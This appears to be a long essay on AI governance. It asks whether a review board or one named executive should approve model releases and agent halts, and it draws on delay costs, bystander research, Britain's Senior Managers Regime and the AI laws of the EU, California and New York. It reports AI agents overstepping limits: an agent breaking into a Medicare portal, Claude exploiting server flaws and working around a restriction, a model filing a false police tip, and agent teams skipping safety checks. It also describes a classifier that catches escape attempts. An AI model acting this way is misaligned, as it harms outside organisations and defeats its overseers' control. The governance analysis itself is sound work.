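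A finished model doesn't change while it waits for release, so a test will give much the same result next Monday as today. During the wait, the company loses sales, users go without the model and competitors keep working, but these losses build up over days and weeks. If major models come out about every 110 days, a one-week review takes up roughly 6 percent of the gap between them.

Time is also short when an agent is running. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around four or five in the morning, Australian time. Nobody could have called a meeting in time to stop it, and an executive acting alone would probably also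 have been too late.

Only software can halt an agent that quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. People still decide what warrants a halt, but they do so in advance, when they choose what the classifier should catch. A board could therefore spend a month on that choice without delaying any halts.

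The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Decision | Time available | What happens during a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on a moving target | Minutes or hours | The target gets away |
| Release of a finished model | Days or weeks | Competitors gain ground and users wait |
| Halt of a running agent | Seconds to hours | The agent carries on |
| Warning to an organisation after an agent breaks in | Hours or days | The weakness stays open to others |

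### Who counts as the enemy

In the comparison with military command, the enemy is usually taken to be a competing developer. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A rival two months behind won't overtake a developer during a one-week review, but it might if every stage of the work were delayed by a week. An enemy commander who sees a headquarters hesitate can attack at that moment, whereas a rival developer mostly follows its own schedule and usually doesn't know that a review is under way.

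An attacker is more like a military enemy, because attackers adapt to what the defender does. But delay before a launch works against them, since someone who wants the model's help to grow a pathogen has to wait for it. The exception is a model that would mainly help defenders, for instance by finding software flaws, because attackers may already have something similar from another company. After the launch, attackers can keep using the model while the board hesitates over a halt.

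The model can also do damage while people deliberate, even if it isn't hostile. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Developers test new models and use them for research long before launch, so a board that holds up only the public release leaves the model running inside the company. To address part of this problem, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. A review that finished within those 14 days would not delay that research further.

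### What a day of delay has to buy

A review is worth its delay if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance that the review prevents a harm, H the size of that harm, c the cost of a day's delay and d the number of days the review adds. The condition is then:

p × H > c × d

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose each day of delay costs $5 million, so a one-week review costs $35 million. Suppose also that misuse of the model in the biology example would do $40 billion of harm if nobody could stop it, but that a company running the model on its own computers could withdraw it in time to limit the harm to $4 billion. For that company, the review is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the harm is more than about 1 in 114 ($35 million divided by $4 billion). If the company has published the weights, it can't withdraw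 the model, and a chance of about 1 in 1,143 is enough.

A board can also use the calculation to estimate how long the review should last. Suppose the chance of the harm is 2 percent without any review, and each week of testing halves the remaining risk.

| Week of review | Added chance of preventing the harm | Benefit if the company can withdraw the model | Benefit if it cannot | Cost of the week |
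|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | $40 million | $400 million | $35 million |
| Second | 0.5% | $20 million | $200 million | $35 million |
| Third | 0.25% | $10 million | $100 million | $35 million |
| Fourth | 0.125% | $5 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| Fifth | 0.0625% | $2.5 million | $25 million | $35 million |

On these numbers, the company should stop the review after one week if it can withdraw the model and after four weeks if it can't. The harm is ten times as large in the second case, but the review is only four times as long because reviewers find less in each extra week.

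The chance p also depends on whether anyone acts on what the reviewers find. If the executive ignores half their warnings, the first week's benefit for a model the company can withdraw falls from $40 million to $20 million, and the review is no longer worth the wait. Even a short review can therefore take too long if the board has little influence.

The company pays for the delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, it would skip the review of a model it could withdraw and spend one week instead of four reviewing a model with published weights. Supporters of an independent veto worry about this incentive problem, which would affect a single executive and a command collective equally.

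King's model adds fewer days, d, to the schedule. A team that follows the tests from the start might do 20 days of work but delay the launch by only two. A board that starts reading after the testers have finished delays it by the full reading time.

People can easily overstate c, since delaying a launch by a week postpones most of the revenue and loses only some of it. But c should also include what users lose by waiting, which a safety team may forget. The least reliable number is p, because there is no settled way to measure it, and an executive who wants to launch can always choose a small value.

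### Testing that companies cut short

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

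In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed those capabilities. If such delays are typical, the assumption that reviewers find half of the remaining risk each week overstates how much short reviews find.

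OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is fair, since a day of automated testing may now cover more than a week of manual testing did in 2023, and the number of days is a crude measure of care. Automation helps less with the kind of testing the two biology specialists did, because people need time to try things.

These press reports cover one company and rely partly on anonymous sources, and they don't show how often other developers cut tests short. But in both cases the complaint was that the company had reviewed its models too fast, a risk that the generals' objection leaves out.

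Some reviews have since become much longer, but they mostly take place while people are already using the model. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July 2026 came out 113 days later. Companies have also delayed some work for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with a release in 2026. It is hard to tell whether the usual test before a launch has become longer. Amodei now wants a law requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Such a law would make it harder for a company to skip the work to meet a launch date, but the company could still rush it.

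### What Anthropic's delay cost

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

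The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came to a very different figure. In its model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gap between six weeks and three days is presumably so large because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods until January and then use them in the delayed run.

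The 14-day wait has a bigger effect in the same model because it applies to every new generation. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for all companies would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

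Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as the end point. They found that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays aren't longer because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the one waiting. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same model and depend on its uncertain assumptions.

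These small numbers are bad news for critics who want AI development to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. But supporters of a review board can find the numbers reassuring. If stopping one stage for six weeks sets a company back by a few days, a board that holds up the same stage for one week should delay the company very little, provided the rest of the research continues.

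A delayed launch is different, because it mainly costs money. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement, although it concerned training and not a launch. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the announcement also included proposals that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

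A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the delay was real or Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. In the passage on the delay, Amodei writes only that "we" decided on it, so it's unclear whether the directors or the trust asked for it. Still, a company in which two executives make most of these decisions chose to wait six weeks, so a delay like this doesn't require a board.

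### Rivals who do not wait

Every delay gives less careful companies a chance to move ahead. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, gave an example in which things have an 80 percent chance of going well if the careful company builds the most powerful AI, but only 60 percent if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad choice because it lowers the chance from 80 percent to 60.

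The result is different for a short review, even with the same numbers. Suppose the careful company has an even chance of getting there first, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70 percent. If a review lowers the company's chance of being first to 49 percent, the overall chance falls to 69.8 percent unless the review makes the company's own AI safer. To break even, the review has to raise the chance of a good outcome if the company is first from 80 percent to about 80.4. A review that finds anything serious should easily do that, but a company that held a hundred such reviews would soon have no chance of being first.

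Dearnaley's argument also assumes that the company can tell it is the careful one, but its rivals presumably think the same of themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races, it leads others to race too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field. If so, a company that skips its review to stay ahead may gain less than it expects, because its rivals will hurry too.

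Despite the race, Amodei wants companies to slow down enough to steer safely. He rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that the lead matters but thinks it is far too short for the many years of slowdown that would make the risk very small. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

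For a board that needs a week or two, whether competitors also wait matters more than the dispute about China. If the law made every developer wait 60 days, a company that spent those days on its own review would hardly fall behind the others. This is why the 1,386 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace all developers, rather than asking their employers to slow down alone.

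### The Medicare breach

Slowness did real damage in the Medicare case, but it came after the break-in. By Australian dates the agent entered the portal on June 19, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10. That is 83 days in all, up to 54 before OpenAI noticed and at least 29 before it told anyone in Australia. (Some accounts start from the American date of June 18 and make it 84 days.)

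OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. But the agent had found a way to make the server run commands without a password, and the agency didn't know about this weakness for nearly three months, during which anyone else who found it could have used it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

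The first 54 days passed because nobody was looking for the breach, which OpenAI found only after the Hugging Face hack in July led it to search billions of old test and training runs. OpenAI said it waited another 29 days because it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the Australian agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The company apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

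The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, so staff saw the email about 36 hours later. Like OpenAI, the agency wanted to be sure before it passed on bad news, so it spent several days confirming that the weakness existed. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

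Involving the most senior person didn't obviously help either. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. If Altman knew about it by then, telling Marles at the meeting would have been faster than the email.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had spent time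 on it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The delay is awkward for Anthropic because Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the same Sydney inquiry on October 6 that the company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". His claim may still be true if Anthropic had only just found the Philadelphia tip, but in that case finding it took most of the 81 days.

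Other Anthropic incidents suggest that detection is often the slow part. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records and, nine days later, reported three break-ins by its models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The search was quick once it began, but it missed a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found that one in August, after it noticed a set of unsearched transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer. METR's request helped Anthropic find the problem sooner.

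### Whether a board caused either delay

Neither Information Age's account of the weeks before OpenAI's email nor OpenAI's stated reason for waiting mentions a board. The published facts about the police tip don't suggest that one was involved either. Both incidents happened during tests, and nothing suggests that either warning had to wait for a release decision. Abolishing the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, or the second signature at Anthropic, would probably not have brought either warning sooner.

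But a board could easily cause such a delay if it had to approve every notice to an outside organisation. Its members would want the full facts for the same reason that OpenAI's investigators did. The remedy is to let someone who has seen the evidence send an incomplete warning the same day. In King's kind of team, that would be the cybersecurity deputy, and under individual command, the executive could authorise a security engineer to do it. On August 12, a two-sentence message to the right person in Canberra would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking for the hole.

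## Whether a board leaves nobody responsible

An engineer with standing permission to send such a warning also knows who will get the blame if nobody sends one. With a board, this is less obvious. Critics claim that people take less care over a decision they share, and that nobody has to answer for it afterwards. The second problem was Freedman's main worry.

### The seizure experiment

The classic evidence for the first claim is an experiment at New York University, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help until the intercom cut out about two minutes into the fit. The students could not hear or speak to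 anyone else during the fit. The experimenters mainly varied how many other people each student thought were listening.

| Others the student thought were listening | Students who sought help before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn about what to do and had not decided against helping.

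The victim did better than the last row suggests, because any of the five listeners could help. If each acts independently with a probability of 31 percent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, which is almost the same as the 85 percent for a single listener. But help came later from the larger group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, whereas nobody in a group of five would have.

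That lost time could do great harm when a board is deciding on a halt. Before a launch, it matters more whether anybody finds the flaw, and several slightly careless reviewers may find it as often as one careful reviewer. But this depends on each of them reading independently. If all seven members of a board rely on the same two-page summary, they will probably miss the same things.

Later research also limits how far the experiment applies. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled decades of such studies and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to do so when more people were present.

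Darley and Latané suggested that communication might counteract the effect. Board members can talk to one another, and unlike the students, they have a job to do. A chair can ask who has read the specialists' full report and, if nobody has, assign it to a named member. The experiment is a good reason to assign the reading this way, though it only weakly supports abolishing the board.

### When having to answer improves thinking

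Another way to make people more careful is to tell them they will have to explain their decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes increases it. People thought hardest when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reasoned than which answer they gave.

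People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves look for arguments in their own defence. Tetlock told Beck, a journalist at The Atlantic, that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but "it's not always good".

Managers react this way too. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes a simulated meeting with professional staff from several advertising agencies, reports that accountability could push managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

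An executive who answers only to a chief executive with a known launch date meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, as does a reviewer whose manager has promised the model to customers. So the generals cannot assume that putting one person in charge will make that person think more carefully. It would probably help more to tell each reviewer, before the test results arrive, that they will have to explain how they reached their view to a director who has not taken a side.

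The director should ask about the reasoning even when a launch goes well. If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, most launches will go well anyway, and an executive judged only on results would learn that a careless review is good enough. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging people on how they decide, but also describes blind spots in that research. One danger is that reviewers will produce tidy paperwork for the director and stop looking for problems that the forms do not mention.

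### Nine AI agents and a missing owner

A recent experiment with AI systems shows something similar to diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In one task, the single agents and the teams had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

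The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28 and discharging the rest would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. Teams built on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two.

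To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem if they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The researchers did not manipulate the behaviours directly, so this does not prove that less checking caused the gap, but it fits that explanation well.

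The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. Appointing a lead without the document helped with some models but not others. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. This is a mild concern for companies that tell their staff that safety is everyone's job.

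The evidence from a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, is weaker. Teams again let through more misinformation, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model, but the three behaviours accounted for only about 16 percent of the difference. A safety lead without the document improved the average score by less than two points. The lead and the document together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

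It is hard to say how much of this applies to people, because the agents in a team were copies of one model, trained to follow instructions closely, with no careers or reputations to protect. All five models were also made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. The coders resemble the departments that prepare a risk assessment more than they resemble a board, since each did one part of the job. A biology tester, a filter engineer and the people who check users' identities may all do good work while nobody tries to misuse the finished system as an attacker would.

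If the result carries over, it supports giving someone authority over the whole system while the work is under way. The safety lead could repair other coders' work, which an executive who signs a document at the end cannot do. King's deputies come closer to the safety lead's role if one of them is in charge of how the parts fit together.

### Many hands after a failure

The claim that nobody has to answer for a shared decision mostly reflects a difficulty for whoever investigates the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

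Suppose the model in the biology example is released and helps someone grow a pathogen. One employee set the danger threshold too high, another booked the specialists for only a week, and a third cut their dissent to half a sentence. The executive who signed had read only that half-sentence. None of these mistakes would have caused the disaster alone, and each person can truthfully say that theirs was small.

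Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, rejects two common responses to government failure, one of which is for the leader to take full responsibility. In politics the leader usually suffers little for doing so, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else at fault. The military rule that a commander answers for everything has the same problem if superiors accept the commander's apology and ask nothing more.

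The other response is to blame only the organisation. Thompson accepts that courts and regulators may need to fine organisations. But if nobody examines what each member did, all members are treated as equally guilty or equally excused. The members also bear much of the punishment, and some will have to carry out the reforms.

He suggests describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused the whole Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but investigators can identify the supervisors who ignored warnings about a piece of safety equipment. Failing to predict a subordinate's exact mistake is also a poor excuse if the mistake was common. An executive at an AI company should expect some testers to run out of time, and should ask whether they did.

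Thompson's criticism of the 9/11 Commission shows why it matters to identify who was responsible, even if nobody wants to punish them. The commission avoided blaming individuals and wrote of a "failure of imagination". Because it often did not identify who had failed to share information or act on it, readers who wanted to prevent another failure could not tell which jobs to change.

Some blame usually remains even after an inquiry has traced every individual mistake, because the harm was larger than all of them together. Thompson would therefore appoint particular people to watch for faults in the organisation itself and correct them. This involves more people, but their duties are precise, so it is clear whom to blame if they neglect them. He also wants these overseers to have no conflicting task. Before the spill, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to promote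 it. Supporters of an independent veto would see the same conflict in an executive who is in charge of both safety and the launch date.

A board does not necessarily make an inquiry harder. If its minutes record who judged the biology results and who accepted the filter, an investigator can examine each of those decisions. If a single executive decided after taking advice in unrecorded conversations, the investigator has little more than the executive's name.

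### A majority against its own reasons

Records help less if the board's decision does not follow from its members' views. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether the model is dangerous without safeguards and whether the safeguards fail. All three agree that the company should block the release only if both are true.

| Reviewer | Is the model dangerous? | Do the safeguards fail? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
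| First | Yes | Yes | Block |
| Second | Yes | No | Release |
| Third | No | Yes | Release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Release |

Two of the three reviewers think the model is dangerous, two think its safeguards fail, and two vote to release it. Each reviewer is consistent, but the board's decision contradicts the rule they all accept, that a dangerous model whose safeguards fail should not be released.

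Each reviewer can answer the two questions in four ways, so three reviewers can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The paradox arises when there is one reviewer of each kind in the table, in any order, which happens in six of them. If every combination were equally likely, it would affect about 9 percent of decisions. Real reviewers share evidence and tend to agree, so the figure for an actual board could be quite different.

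The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two questions and basing its decision on the answers. It would then block the release, although two of its three members would have launched. Neither method is obviously fairer, and the company has to choose one before knowing which result it will give.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use this kind of paradox in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group's judgements are not simply its members' judgements added together. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand what is at stake, and has control over what it does. A company with a working review process can meet all three conditions. List and Pettit also worry that if only individuals can be responsible, people could set up an organisation so that it does harm while every member has an excuse.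 Blaming the organisation as well gives its members a reason to change how it decides.

Suppose the model in the table was dangerous and its safeguards failed. The first reviewer voted to block it, the second trusted the filter, and the third doubted that the model could help anyone grow a pathogen. Pettit had argued earlier that a group may be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call this a "problem of no hands" and say they think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. In other work, they distinguish a case in which no individual is responsible from one in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

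The three reviewers seem to fit the second description. The second reviewer has to explain a wrong judgement about the filter, and the third a wrong judgement about the biology. An inquiry can ask for these explanations only if the minutes record both answers, because a two-to-one vote for release doesn't show the reasons behind it.

But perhaps both made reasonable mistakes on the evidence they had. Even then, the board used a voting rule that ignored two majorities for the view that the launch was unsafe. Whoever chose that rule should answer for it, which is the kind of responsibility for design that Thompson has in mind.

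King's command collective does not vote, but its head could make the same mistake. An executive who asks three deputies only whether to launch will hear two say yes. Asking them the two questions separately would reveal the problem. Before deciding, the executive could then have the second and third deputies examine each other's evidence.

### Britain's named bankers

Britain has tried naming individuals on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it very hard to take action against senior bankers. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) criticised an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" inside the banks. The commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, compared the failures to *Murder on the Orient Express*, in which all the suspects had a part in the killing, according to the New Statesman (2013).

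The commission proposed that a bank keep its committees but assign every important responsibility to a senior individual, who would remain responsible even if a committee made the decision or someone else did the work. This is close to the rule for military commanders, except that it divides responsibility by area among several senior people.

The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 for banks and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. A firm writes a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. Regulators have had to approve each appointment. If something goes wrong, they can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The commission had wanted managers to prove they had taken such steps, but Parliament later dropped the idea.

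The Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed banks and insurers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95 percent of those that responded thought the regime had improved behaviour. Most also thought individual accountability worked well alongside a board's collective responsibility, though a few reported some tension.

The evaluation acknowledges that firms may not be frank with their own regulator. Reid adds, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms under the regime. In a separate survey of bank employees, the share who agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. This is better evidence, but there was no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime, and the survey covered more banks over time.

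Despite the enthusiasm for the regime, senior managers rarely faced consequences. In about four and a half years, firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. The regulator had opened investigations into 26 people, but the cases that had led to action mostly concerned breaches of older rules. It had never formally rejected an applicant, though 98 applications were withdrawn in the last year alone. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concludes that inconsistent messages and hesitant application have held the regime back, though the low number of disciplinary cases might also mean that managers were behaving well.

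### What Britain is changing

The government and the regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out the government's plans the following April. Firms would no longer have a statutory duty to certify less senior staff every year, and they could make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. These changes need new legislation. Named managers would remain accountable, which suggests that the government values individual accountability more than the procedures for certification and approval.

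The first, smaller changes did not need legislation, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) brought most of its changes into force on April 24, 2026. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), a firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application to replace a senior manager who leaves suddenly. The conduct rules for senior managers apply to whoever fills in, even though no regulator has approved that person. An AI developer needs a similar rule for halts, because the executive in charge may be asleep or on a plane when an agent misbehaves, and the deputy on duty should know that the decision is theirs.

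Some respondents to HM Treasury warned against cutting too many senior roles. They said gaps could open between the remaining roles, or the people who held them could end up with more than their share of the responsibility. An AI company that names a single person for all its releases should expect the second problem.

### A scapegoat with a title

The British commission wanted to stop powerful people from escaping blame. A company can make the opposite mistake by blaming an executive who signs releases but cannot postpone one. After an accident, it dismisses the executive and announces a successor. The people who set the launch date keep their jobs, and the successor cannot postpone a release either.

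The British test of reasonable steps offers a scapegoated manager some protection, because it depends on what the manager could have done. But if the manager could have done nothing, the manager is cleared and nobody at the company is responsible. The regime partly deals with this by covering chief executives and board chairs, so an investigator can ask who gave the manager an impossible job.

A developer can check for the problem before it appoints anyone. The person should be able to read the raw results, talk to the testers without going through a manager, order more tests and delay a launch. In the biology example, an executive who had these powers and never asked why the specialists had only a week would deserve the blame. An executive who asked for a month and was overruled should be able to show a written refusal that names the person who made it. Having to put their name on the refusal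 would also make that person think a little harder about the decision.

*Banking culture and collective responsibility* (2013), a memorandum to the British commission, points out that middle and junior staff together know more than chief executives or boards. It argues that measures against individuals must be combined with a strategy for the whole firm. The same surely applies to a company where a few engineers understand the tests, because a named executive can act only on what those engineers are willing to report.

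### What the laws on AI require

Three sets of rules for advanced AI deal with responsibility inside companies, but none of them requires a named person to approve each release.

| Rules | What they require inside the company | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A clear allocation of responsibility for severe risks at every level | The company, under the EU's AI Act |
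| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that describes internal governance | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework much like California's | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European code is the most specific. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter separates four tasks: overseeing the management of severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management, executives who run research or products manage the risks, and another executive who does not run those activities support and monitor the work. This is similar to the Navy's division between the programme manager and the technical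 authority, although the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. Companies that sign also agree to give the people they appoint enough staff, money, information and computing power, which makes those people less likely to become powerless scapegoats.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures this happens, but they can choose a board, an executive or something else. The law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Officers and directors must hear about those reports at least every quarter, so they would find it harder to claim later that nobody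 had told them.

New York came closer to naming a responsible person. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 required each large developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that rewrote it to resemble California's law. Neither version specified who must approve a release.

All three let regulators punish the company, but unlike the British regime, they give regulators no list of executives who must each show what they did to prevent a failure. Posts such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer therefore exist because a company chose to create them. California's law gives that choice some force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework requires a particular officer to approve every release, the state can fine the company for launching without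 that approval, but it cannot fine the officer for approving a launch without reading the assessment.

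## Whether a group judges risk better than one person

An executive can read an entire risk assessment and still misjudge the risk. King argues that generals began to share command because modern operations are too complex for one person. If AI models are also too complex for one person, a team should judge their safety better than one executive would. Whether it does depends mostly on how much the members' mistakes differ and on the rule for combining their views into a decision.

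### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous, and each of five reviewers judges it correctly 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three reviewers are right. There are ten ways to pick three reviewers out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance of a correct majority is:

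(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A board that decides by majority vote is right more often than any one of its members if the members judge independently, are equally accurate, and are each right more than half the time. But if each reviewer is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority on a five-member board is right about 32 percent of the time, and a bigger board does even worse.

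| Each reviewer is right | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% |

Experts might do worse than a coin toss if a model had a dangerous ability that the standard tests don't detect, because reviewers who trust those tests would mostly call the model safe and outvote the few who had doubts. An executive who listened to the two biology specialists might do better than a vote.

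### When one reviewer can block

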